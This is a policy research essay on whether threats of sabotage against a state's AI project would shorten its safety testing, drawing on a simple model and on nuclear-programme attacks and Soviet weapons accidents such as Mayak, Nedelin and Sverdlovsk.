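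| Attack hazard per month | Months of safety work | Risk of catastrophe if completed | Value of the project to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.9 | 8.3% | 0.36 |
| 1% | 14.7 | 11.5% | 0.24 |
| 3% | 11.0 | 16.7% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 20.6% | 0.06 |
| 10% | 6.1 | 27.3% | 0.01 |

These risks apply only to a project that survives to completion, and the total risk also depends on how many projects an attack stops.

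The last column shows the project's value to the state, which falls from 0.36 without the threat to 0.12 at a hazard of 3%. The threat therefore makes a state give up the project if its fallback, such as an agreement that also limits its rival, is worth between 0.12 and 0.36. A state whose fallback is worth less than 0.12 continues and cuts its safety work.

The same state can also react in both ways as the threat grows. If its fallback is worth 0.2, it continues until the hazard reaches about 1.5% a month, by which point it accepts a 13% risk of catastrophe instead of 8.3%. Above that hazard, it stops. A threat too weak to stop the project therefore only makes it more dangerous.

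However, the state gains little by cutting safety work. If it kept to its original 18 months under a 3% hazard, the project would be worth 0.10 to it instead of 0.12. A law or a cautious minister might be enough to protect the tests. The incentive to give up the project can be much larger.

### Which assumptions matter

The formula for p* does not include the 24 months of development. If the state spends more on chips and finishes development sooner, the project becomes more valuable, but the state still does only 11 months of safety work under a 3% hazard. Extra money would protect safety work only if it bought more safety per month, for example by letting several teams test the system at once.

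The amount of safety work depends instead on the hazard during that work. A state that can test the finished model at a hidden site goes back to doing 18 months of it, while one that faces a 15% hazard during testing does less than five months and accepts a risk of about 31%.

A rising hazard of attack is more plausible than the constant one in the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that states are unlikely to go to war readily to stop a rival's AI project, partly because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction. It argues that war is more likely once a rival's leading AIs are clearly in an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement. Covert sabotage could start earlier and with less risk to the attacker, but it gives the targeted state no reason to hurry if it goes unnoticed.

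The result also depends on how bad the state thinks an attack would be. If the state values a stopped project at minus 1 instead of 0, as bad as a catastrophe, then under a 3% hazard it does only about six months of safety work and accepts a 27% risk. Continuing is then worth about minus 0.37, so the state would continue only if stopping voluntarily were even worse, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr believe it is. If they are right, the threat does not stop the project but cuts its safety work by about two-thirds.

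The threat still reduces safety work when the catastrophe is worse. If the state values the catastrophe at minus 9 instead of minus 1, it does 34 months of safety work and accepts a 1.7% risk without the threat, but does 27 months and accepts a 3.3% risk with it. Both risks are much lower than when the catastrophe is worth minus 1. The size of the catastrophe affects the state's choice here, unlike in Tan's race, because no rival is about to cause the same catastrophe anyway.

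Finally, the model assumes that the risk of attack is the same however carefully the state behaves. A threat that eased as safety work increased could lengthen testing instead of shortening it.

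## What states did when their nuclear programmes were attacked or threatened

Governments have faced a choice like the one in these models over nuclear weapons. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear plants in the early 1960s, and the Soviet Union hinted at doing so in 1969. Iran's enemies have sabotaged its equipment, killed its scientists and bombed its enrichment plants. The question here is whether Iraq, China and Iran then sped up, hid, dispersed, centralized or stopped their programmes, and whether accidents became more likely.

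The effect of attacks and threats on accident risk is the hardest part to judge. Nuclear specialists distinguish safety, which means preventing accidents, from safeguards, the inspections that check whether a state is diverting material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, reports in detail on safeguards, and historians have mostly studied how soon a country might have got the bomb. Neither the IAEA's reports nor the histories contain much about how carefully engineers worked under threat.

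### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, later known as Osirak. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, said publicly that it was a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, describes how Israel first tried covert sabotage. In April 1979 its agents set off explosions at a factory near Toulouse that damaged reactor cores bound for Iraq, and they may also have murdered three engineers working for the Iraqi programme. The project continued, and on 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the main reactor in under two minutes, before it had started operating.

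That September Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979 on suspicion of helping the opposition. He told Jafar to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Iraq's nuclear programme also disappeared from outside view. Before the attack, French technicians had been at Osirak continuously, and the IAEA had planned to visit every two to four weeks. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq built elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their factories, mask heat that reconnaissance might detect, and put up "blow-away" walls, which would leave enough of a bombed building standing for quick repairs.

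The numbers alone don't show how much of this the strike caused. Iraq had been at war with Iran since September 1980, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi scientist, said that Saddam had ordered a weapon in December 1979, eighteen months before the strike, but his testimony is disputed, and Saddam's son-in-law called him a professional liar. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), used newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that did not exist before. She thinks Iraq wanted Osirak mainly to gain know-how it would need if it later got a better reactor that nobody inspected.

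Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter considers the strike's best defender, argues that it gained crucial time. Iraq had planned to make its bomb from plutonium, which forms inside a running reactor. Without Osirak, it had to enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. It could not solve the supply and engineering problems, and still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

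Reiter replies that Osirak would not have produced a bomb either. Tamsett assumed that the reactor could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, but estimates at the time ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA's) to 8 (Israel's), and even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5. To divert enough for a single weapon, Iraqi staff would have had to move highly radioactive rods about 1,200 times in front of French colleagues, and France could have cut off the fuel. The enrichment programme faced no such obstacles from foreigners. One former inspector estimated that it would have yielded enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

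Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees with both men. She writes that the strike forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route and that the programme was grossly inefficient, but that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

Iraq clearly spent more and hid more, but it is less clear whether it hurried. The one definite acceleration in Reiter's history came after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, when war with the United States had become likely. This looks more like racing to invulnerability than anything else in the Iraqi record, but it failed, and the bombing began five months after the invasion.

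Reiter records no accidents, but Iraq did plan a reactor that could easily have been more dangerous than Osirak, the one Israel destroyed. In 1985 it secretly started Project 182, a reactor it meant to fit with heat exchangers, pumps and generators salvaged from Osirak, with no French engineers or inspectors to check it. Iraq dropped the project around 1988, while it was still on paper.

### China in the 1960s

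China's enemies threatened its programme but never bombed it. Mao Zedong authorised the programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, so an outside threat helped create it. He kept it secret from the beginning. Staff used code names such as Plant 404, and key sites were so far inland that American spy planes struggled to reach them.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to trace how seriously Washington considered attacking China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed options that ran from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon, though their acting chairman thought open force unrealistic. In July President Kennedy sent an envoy to Moscow to ask whether the Soviet Union would act against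 China or accept American action. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wasn't interested, and said a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men to the plant at Baotou without being shot down.

By December 1963 the US Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional air strikes on China's nuclear facilities. It needed so many flights that they suggested looking into a nuclear attack as well. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. President Johnson was facing an election and wanted no confrontation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

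If the United States had attacked China's nuclear programme in 1963, it might well have hit the wrong place. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium and believed that Baotou housed a plutonium reactor. Baotou had no such reactor, and China's first bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. The analysts had photographs of the Lanzhou plant, its transmission lines and the hydroelectric station that would power it. They still judged the plant too small to make weapons-grade material, when it was only months from producing enough for a bomb.

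It is difficult to say how the threat affected the programme. Chinese leaders had reason to suspect an attack from the press alone, because the columnist Stewart Alsop wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* in autumn 1963 that Kennedy's inner circle had agreed in principle to keep China from becoming a nuclear power. But China had adopted secrecy and remote sites before the Americans made their plans, so the plans cannot explain those choices. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, whereas the United States had taken seven years. Fear, ambition and the quarrel with Moscow may each have driven that pace.

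Fear of attack had a much clearer effect on the rest of Chinese industry. Between 1964 and 1971, the government built a huge, self-sufficient industrial base in the remote south-west and west as a strategic reserve in case of war (Naughton 1988, *The Third Front*). It kept this building programme top secret for years. The chosen provinces' share of national investment rose from 30% or less to about 50% (Batson 2020, *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*). *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024) puts the cost at nearly 40% of the national construction budget from 1964 to 1980, and describes a second tier of backup arms factories in the mountains of other provinces. Some of the plants are still running, including a large steelworks at Panzhihua, but Chinese writers have since discussed the programme's huge costs and the problems it left behind.

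The Third Front protected far more than China's nuclear programme, and Chinese leaders would probably have built it even without one. But it shows how much a frightened government will spend on protection. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the expense of burying a data centre to deter states. China was then far poorer than any state now building frontier AI, yet it bore this kind of expense for well over a decade. However, a state that expects superintelligence soon would not have a decade to spend on protection.

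China faced another threat to its nuclear programme in 1969, this time from the Soviet Union. Chinese and Soviet troops fought over a river island in March, and in August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union struck China's nuclear sites. China agreed to border talks that autumn but made no concessions on its nuclear weapons and went on testing them.

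### Iran

According to Reiter, other states, including Iran, also responded to Israel's attack on Osirak by dispersing and concealing their nuclear facilities. In 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant near the city of Qom that it had kept secret.

By that time Iran's enemies had turned to quieter methods. The Stuxnet worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens looked normal. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iran blamed Israel. None of this stopped enrichment, perhaps partly because Stuxnet, as Abecassis noted, left most of the centrifuges it could reach undamaged.

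In 2015 Iran agreed to cap its uranium enrichment at 3.67% in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist who had led Iran's earlier weapons research. Within days the Iranian parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20% and threatened to curtail inspections. An explosion damaged Natanz in April 2021, and that week Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, close to the weapons-grade level of 90%.

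Sabotage probably contributed to the acceleration, as the timing suggests, but Iran was also trying to force the United States to lift sanctions, and members of parliament had been working on their law before Fakhrizadeh died. A government can also use an attack as an opportunity to do something it already wanted to do.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to the Reuters report *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. In February 2026 the IAEA and Western governments believed that most of this uranium was intact, according to *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*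 (Dawn, 2026). Diplomats said that much of it had been stored in tunnels at Isfahan.

Inspections then collapsed in two stages. The IAEA (2025) told its board that by November 2025 inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had missed, but to none of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more strikes on nuclear sites, and the agency stopped all inspections in Iran. It resumed them only at the Bushehr power plant. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Two months later Bushehr was still the only site open to inspectors. Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's terms had been met.

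In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). That is evidence against Iran racing to build a bomb, at least at the sites that satellites can watch. But Iran also has a fourth enrichment plant, which it declared on 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, and which inspectors have never seen. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where satellites have photographed vehicles coming and going. Inspectors could tell whether the programme has stopped or is continuing underground, but they are shut out.

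There is slightly more evidence about accidents for Iran than for Iraq. Two days after the second war began, the IAEA (2026) reported no radiation above normal background levels. The worst scare it described that spring happened outside Iran, at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that a drone had hit an electrical installation there on 17 May, and the plant had to use backup diesel generators. Staff kept the reactors safe. Nobody outside Iran can say how carefully its engineers are handling uranium in damaged or buried buildings.

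### Counting the attacks

Three countries are too few to show what usually happens. The best-known study of more cases, *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011), examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime attacks did, but only modestly. Wartime raids caused less delay, because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

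The peacetime result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on so few cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, Israel's attacks on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and on a Syrian reactor in 2007. Both targets had concentrated their programmes at a single facility. The Syrian case comes closest to an attack ending a nuclear programme, since Syria is not known to have rebuilt its reactor.

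Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that bombing would work against Iran, since its facilities were spread out, some were probably secret, and it had the experts to rebuild quickly. They were partly right. Spreading the work across three plants did not protect the plants from two powerful air forces, but the attackers lost track of the uranium. Rebuilding has been slower than Fuhrmann and Kreps expected, if it has started at all.

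Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a programme came well before the danger was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. A state that wanted to sabotage a rival's AI project would face the same problem, because an attack could do the most damage in the early stages, when other governments would find it hardest to accept.

How a state reacts to an attack may also depend on how advanced its programme is. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), Braut-Hegghammer suggests that a state with only a small programme may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while one that is partway to making its own nuclear fuel might either give up or continue. A state that has mastered the whole process has sunk costs, trained people and powerful officials with an interest in carrying on, so an attack may speed up its programme.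 This is a hypothesis, and Iran's case has not yet settled it. If it holds for AI, it counts against MAIM, because the United States and China both have advanced programmes, with thousands of engineers who know how to train a frontier model again.

### Reading the cases for AI

States do not choose which nuclear programmes to attack at random, so it is hard to measure an attack's effect by comparing targets with other states. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009), which covers attacks and seriously considered attacks from 1941 to 2000, found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the target to use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The ruler of such a state might have enlarged the programme anyway, so some of the growth in Iraq's programme after Israel's 1981 attack may have come from the same ambition that prompted the attack. The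 threat and the programme also made each other worse, and there is no case of Iraq without an Israeli attack to compare with.

Wildeford and Delaney consider deterring sabotage by promising retaliation. Fuhrmann and Kreps's study also found that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. However, most of the targets had no nuclear weapons, while the United States and China have them.

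Successful threats are also likely to be missing from the record. A government that gave up its plans because it feared an attack would have little reason to say so, and might never have built anything an enemy would consider bombing. These cases are therefore more useful for studying failed threats than for estimating how often threats fail.

Given those limits, there is much stronger evidence that states became more secretive than that they sped up. Iraq hid its weapons work from inspectors after 1981, and Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed plants since 2025. An AI developer that shut out its outside reviewers for fear of spies or saboteurs would be doing something similar. Only Iraq in 1990 clearly sped up because war was coming, while Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60% had several causes.

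But a bomb programme may be a poor place to look for haste, because no minister can order it to skip its slowest job, making the plutonium or enriched uranium. A minister can skip the tests at the end of an AI project, so haste might cut more safety work there than it did in Iraq. The Soviet bomb programme was never bombed, but it offers a fuller record of how hurry and secrecy affect accidents.

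A large AI project would be harder to hide than a nuclear programme. After 1981 Iraq switched from a reactor, which is large and sits in one place, to enrichment machinery that it could spread among ordinary-looking buildings. Iran put some of its centrifuges under a mountain. Nobody has yet found a comparable way to hide the training of the largest AI models, though distributed training may provide one later. Until it does, a threatened state that wants to carry on has fewer ways to hide its work than Iraq had, so it may bargain or rely mainly on speed to protect its project.

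Even if a data centre cannot be hidden, a rival counting its cooling towers could misjudge a model as badly as the American analysts misjudged Lanzhou.

Bombing wrecked Iran's large, fixed enrichment plants but left its uranium, which was small enough to move, unaccounted for. If inspectors ever get back into the tunnels at Isfahan, they can weigh any uranium they find and compare it with the 440 kilograms they knew about. Model weights are far easier to move than uranium, and because they can be copied, an inspector who found one set would not know how many others there were.

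## Accidents in secret Soviet weapons programmes

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb when only the United States had any. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Soviet leaders wanted their own bomb before anyone could use one against them. Their programme is therefore the nearest historical match for racing to invulnerability, although nobody ever attacked it. It was extremely secret and had many accidents, which doctors and historians have reconstructed since the Soviet state began to release records around 1990.

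Two later Soviet disasters, a missile explosion on a launch pad in 1960 and an anthrax leak in 1979, also happened in secret weapons programmes. Fear of a preventive strike did not cause either of them, so they are better evidence about the effects of deadlines and secrecy than of threats.

### The first reactor at Mayak

Mayak, in the southern Urals, was the first Soviet plutonium works. Its reactor turned some of the uranium in thousands of small metal slugs into plutonium, a chemical plant dissolved the slugs to extract the plutonium, and a third plant made it into metal for bombs. Stalin wanted a bomb in 1948. Kosenko (2010), a physician who treated people irradiated by Mayak, tells its history in *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia*, using her own work and the memoirs of Mayak's engineers and doctors.

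The reactor started on 19 June 1948 with all the uranium the country had, including defective slugs, so there was no replacement load. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had originally asked for 200 tonnes of uranium metal when he had only 700 grams of powder. After one day some slugs had fused to the graphite around them, and the operators had to stop the reactor and bore them out by hand. When slugs fused again a month later, the agency in charge refused to authorise a shutdown and told the staff to manage with the equipment they had.

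By January 1949 the aluminium pipes that held the slugs had corroded, the graphite was wet, and the reactor could not keep running. Kurchatov and Lavrenti Beria, the security chief whom Stalin had put in charge of the project, decided with two other officials to save the uranium. Workers pulled 39,000 slugs up into the reactor hall and sorted them by hand so that the good ones could be reused. Efim Slavsky, then the chief engineer, recalled that they had switched off the audible radiation alarm and made the visual one less sensitive. Kurchatov spent a night in the hall examining slugs through a magnifying glass, and Slavsky thought Kurchatov might have died if he had stayed until the sorting was finished. Kosenko found no figures for the radiation in different parts of the hall, so nobody can estimate the doses.

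The chemical plant sometimes saved time by cutting short the storage of slugs from the reactor. Fresh slugs are intensely radioactive, and the rules required the plant to store them for more than 20 days while the shortest-lived isotopes decayed. When managers in a hurry for plutonium did not wait, the chemists received higher doses. As with the final tests on an AI model, anyone in authority could cut storage short, because the plutonium already existed and safety was the main reason to wait.

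### What the workers knew, and what it cost them

The historian Kate Brown writes that security officials made workers memorise complicated blueprints but kept them ignorant of the materials they handled. The first two patients diagnosed with acute radiation sickness, in 1950, were soldiers. One group of patients had dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant and sat on its edge. When they became nauseous, medical staff treated them for food poisoning and sent them back. Doctors at the plant's medical department had no access to records of accidents and doses before 1954.

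Until 1953 the average worker received about 200 milligrays or more of external radiation a year, according to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*. This exceeded the plant's own limit in its first years of 15 roentgens, or roughly 140 milligrays. The average excludes radiation from inhaled plutonium dust. Workers had no respirators between 1949 and 1958, and the plant did not systematically test their urine for plutonium until the early 1970s. *Radiation Risks of Leukemia, Lymphoma and Multiple Myeloma Incidence* explains that plutonium doses are therefore available for only 38% of the people who worked in the two plants where they were most likely to inhale it.

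No one can give a reliable death toll. *Beyond Chernobyl* estimates that about 6,000 workers received more than 1 sievert between 1946 and 1960, enough to cause radiation sickness if received all at once. *Beyond Two-Stage Models for Lung Carcinogenesis in the Mayak Workers* reports 895 lung cancer deaths by 2008 among 25,757 former workers. Many of the workers smoked, so plutonium caused only some of these deaths. The figures also leave out former prisoners who had built secret sites. In July 1949 the government ordered them to remote camps, where they could not mix with anyone else, and Kosenko could find nothing about what happened to them.

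Brown calls the result a catastrophe deadlier than an attack like the one on Hiroshima, which probably killed more than 70,000 people. The studies of workers and neighbours do not support a toll that high, although they leave out most of the prisoners and soldiers.

Production targets could be dangerous even without a shortage of time. In March 1953 Alexandr Karatygin, a shift supervisor, poured plutonium solution into a container that, according to the records, had room for it. The container already held five unrecorded litres, and the mixture began a chain reaction. Surgeons had to amputate both his legs. A senior nuclear official later blamed the production plan, because managers who feared punishment for a shortfall kept a secret reserve of plutonium to make up any losses.

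### Waste in the Techa river

The plant's designers meant to store the most radioactive waste in tanks and release no more than 10 curies a day into the Techa, a small river beside the plant. They called this arrangement temporary because they had found no good way to treat the waste and had no time to develop one. The government then demanded much more plutonium. By 1950 the tanks were overflowing, and the plant was releasing about 4,300 curies a day, with unofficial releases of up to 100,000.

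According to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*, the plant released 2.75 million curies in all, 95% of it between March 1950 and November 1951. Kosenko puts the total at almost 3 million, but stresses that the plant kept no record at the time. Managers had installed no flow meters or radiation instruments at the outfall, citing the need for secrecy.

Around 27,000 people lived in 39 villages along the Techa, and most of them drank from it. The plant first measured the water's radioactivity in July 1951, about two and a half years after the dumping began, and the men who took samples had orders to hide what they were doing. Officials first banned the use of river water in December 1952 but classified the order. They told villagers that the water carried the bacteria that cause brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can catch. The villagers did not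 believe them, and in summer 1953 collective farms installed pumps to irrigate thousands of hectares from the river. Nuclear officials then asked to add a harmless, unpleasant substance to the water so that people would avoid it, but the Health Ministry refused.

The authorities eventually moved several thousand people out of about 20 villages. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* describes an analysis that attributes about 20 of 50 leukaemia deaths along the river to radiation. Other cancers also increased, but it is much harder to say how many of the resulting deaths were due to radiation, partly because nobody had examined the villagers before 1951.

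### The waste-tank explosion of 1957

Mayak's storage tanks needed constant cooling, because radioactive waste produces heat. In 1957 one tank's cooling failed and nobody repaired it. The waste dried out, and on 29 September 70 to 80 tonnes of nitrate and acetate salts exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tonnes of TNT.

The explosion released about 20 million curies. Some 90% fell on the site, and a cloud carried the rest more than 300 kilometres north-east. *Beyond Chernobyl* gives a total ten times higher, which looks like a mistake, so its estimate of workers' doses may also be unreliable. According to Slavsky, by then the minister responsible, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was furious partly because foreign guests would arrive within weeks for the fortieth anniversary of the revolution.

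Managers acted much faster than they had on the Techa, evacuating the soldiers from a nearby barracks within 10 hours. But the director did not at first believe the readings from the villages, and evacuating the 1,100 people in the worst-affected ones took 7 to 14 days. By then they had received an average of about 520 millisieverts, roughly two centuries of natural background radiation. Officials didn't tell them why they had to leave. One man who lost his 10-month-old daughter remembered that when soldiers shot the livestock, a rumour spread that the people would be next.

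Doctors found no radiation sickness among the villagers they examined, or among the 5,029 plant employees whom researchers later registered as having helped to clean up. Other accounts claim 200 deaths or more. Neither figure is a reliable total, because those employees were only about 15% of the cleanup workers. Most of the workers were soldiers from construction units, who numbered at least 20,000. The army discharged many of them as soon as they had finished, without recording their doses.

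Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, revealed the explosion to Western readers in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989.

The accident was indirectly connected to the arms race. In the rush of the late 1940s, the designers put off the problem of waste, and the plant went on to produce far more of it than they had planned for. By 1957 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, and there is no sign that a deadline caused the cooling to fail.

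### The Nedelin explosion

The rocket accident of October 1960 had much simpler causes. The first Soviet intercontinental missile, the R-7, took hours to fuel, so an enemy could have destroyed it before it left the ground. Its successor, the R-16, used propellants that could stay in the tanks longer, but they were poisonous and caught fire on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted the R-16 to make its first flight before 7 November, the anniversary of the revolution.

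After crews had fuelled the rocket at the Baikonur launch site, they found leaks and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain it before repairing it, but Nedelin had them work on it while it was fuelled, with many more people nearby than the rules allowed, and he sat close by to watch. On the evening of 24 October the control system sent a signal that ignited the second-stage engine. Its flame burned through the first stage below, and the rocket exploded.

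In 1994, a state commission counted 78 dead, while other estimates run above 120. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not admit the truth until 1989.

Rushing to meet a deadline two weeks away set the programme back more than three months. The next R-16 launch was on 2 February 1961, from a neighbouring pad. The missile competition with the United States explains why Nedelin wanted the R-16, and the vulnerability of the R-7 gave him a military reason to want it soon, but his deadline was ceremonial. The case is therefore good evidence that a powerful man with a deadline can override safety rules, but weak evidence about what a state does when it expects an attack.

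### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people now called Yekaterinburg, was working with anthrax. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so a leak would reveal a treaty violation as well as an accident.

Most accounts blame a missing air filter. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* blames a miscommunication about a filter that someone had taken out for cleaning. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to put it back. These may all be versions of one story, and none of them mentions a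 deadline. Outsiders could not check the story, because Frontline also reported that Western inspectors had never entered the laboratory.

The place and date are much more certain because of the evidence in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). The researchers interviewed victims' families, read gravestones and worked out where 66 of the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them had been in a narrow strip that ran 4 kilometres south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction for most of Monday 2 April, and hardly ever for the rest of the month. Meselson and colleagues estimated that the cloud contained between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores.

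"The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" documented 66 deaths. Soviet doctors had reported 64, an official list for compensating families named 68 people, witnesses have spoken of about 105, and one article claimed as many as a thousand.

The government blamed contaminated meat. Officials burned uninspected meat at roadblocks and put up posters about sick animals, and police shot stray dogs. Medical teams gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics began vaccinating people in mid-April, but the doctors did not know that everyone downwind of the laboratory on 2 April was at risk. Fatal cases most often began 9 or 10 days after exposure, and one began after 43. Many victims were still well a week after the leak. A warning from the military at that point might have led doctors to give them antibiotics in time. If the laboratory's staff knew what had happened, as Alibekov's account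 implies, some of the victims probably died because of the secrecy.

It also misled outsiders. The KGB confiscated the hospital records. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised American officials, at first doubted that there had been a leak, partly because, according to the National Security Archive, an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson could not do his fieldwork until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

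### The American programmes

The United States also had accidents and dangerous releases in these years. Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. In its first years, its operators processed uranium slugs after short cooling periods, which released hundreds of thousands of curies of radioactive iodine over the surrounding farms. In December 1949 they deliberately dissolved slugs that had cooled for only about 16 days, apparently to test instruments for detecting Soviet plutonium plants from the air. The public did not learn of these releases until 1986.

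Kate Brown has made the most detailed comparison of the two plants. In Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017), an interview about her book, she calls the contamination at both "disasters by design" because managers dumped waste as part of normal operations. At the Wilson Center, she also blamed misinformation, hopefulness and, above all, pressure. Physics World reported her estimate that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades, about twice as much as Chernobyl.

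Although the totals were similar, the harm to people differed greatly. Mayak's workers received substantially higher external doses than Hanford's, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*, and inhaled much more plutonium than American workers in similar jobs. The popular science site Big Think cites Russian estimates from the 1980s that radiation from two isotopes was about 1,000 times higher in the Techa, a small river near Mayak, than downstream of Hanford on the Columbia, one of North America's largest rivers. The difference in river size explains part of that gap, but geography is a less likely explanation for the gap in workers' doses. Both plants operated in secret and in a hurry, but Mayak's managers had prisoners and conscripts they could treat as expendable.

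The worst American accident of the period happened during the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device the previous August, and the United States wanted a bomb its aircraft could carry. The designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. The test went ahead although the winds had become less favourable, and fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. The main error was the assumption about lithium, and more time would have helped only if somebody had thought to measure how that form of it behaved.

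### How much to blame on fear

Fear of American attack best explains the Soviet hurry between 1945 and August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. The decision to save the uranium by hand dates from that period, and the practice of sending slugs to the chemists early began then too. Most of the dumping in the Techa came later, starting in March 1950. Fear may still have played a part, because the United States had far more bombs and the Korean War began that June. But by then the Soviet Union had ended the American monopoly, and its leaders were expanding their arsenal.

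Even in the first period, Soviet leaders feared that the United States would bomb or coerce their country. Kosenko's sources do not describe managers who hurried because they expected an attack on Mayak itself. The history supports the general claim that a frightened state will accept terrible risks to finish a weapon, but it is only indirect evidence about MAIM, which threatens the project rather than the country.

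The Soviet leaders could also conclude that haste had worked. American officials had expected a Soviet bomb in 1954 or 1955, but it came in 1949. Skipping safety measures accounts for only part of the time saved, because spies had supplied the American design, but the leaders had no military reason to regret it.

Several other causes would have produced accidents without any threat. Brown describes a plant whose managers cut training and radiation monitoring because of a tight budget. One director of the chemical plant attributed many early mistakes to ignorance, since everyone was doing the work for the first time. The Soviet command system made both problems worse, because a manager who reported bad news could expect punishment. Workers' doses began to fall after 1953, the year Stalin died and Beria lost power. Secrecy continued, so it cannot have been the only reason the doses had been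 so high. But the plant had also gained five years of experience by then, and the figures cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the change in leadership.

### What secrecy did to learning

Mayak's managers learned from some of their mistakes while the plant was still secret. From the beginning they recorded the external radiation doses of their regular workers, whom they needed, and over time they reduced those doses. They were much slower to learn about harm to people they did not need, such as conscripts, who left after three months, and people along the river, where there were no instruments to measure radiation. A secret state AI project might likewise notice accidents that delayed its own work and miss those that hurt other people.

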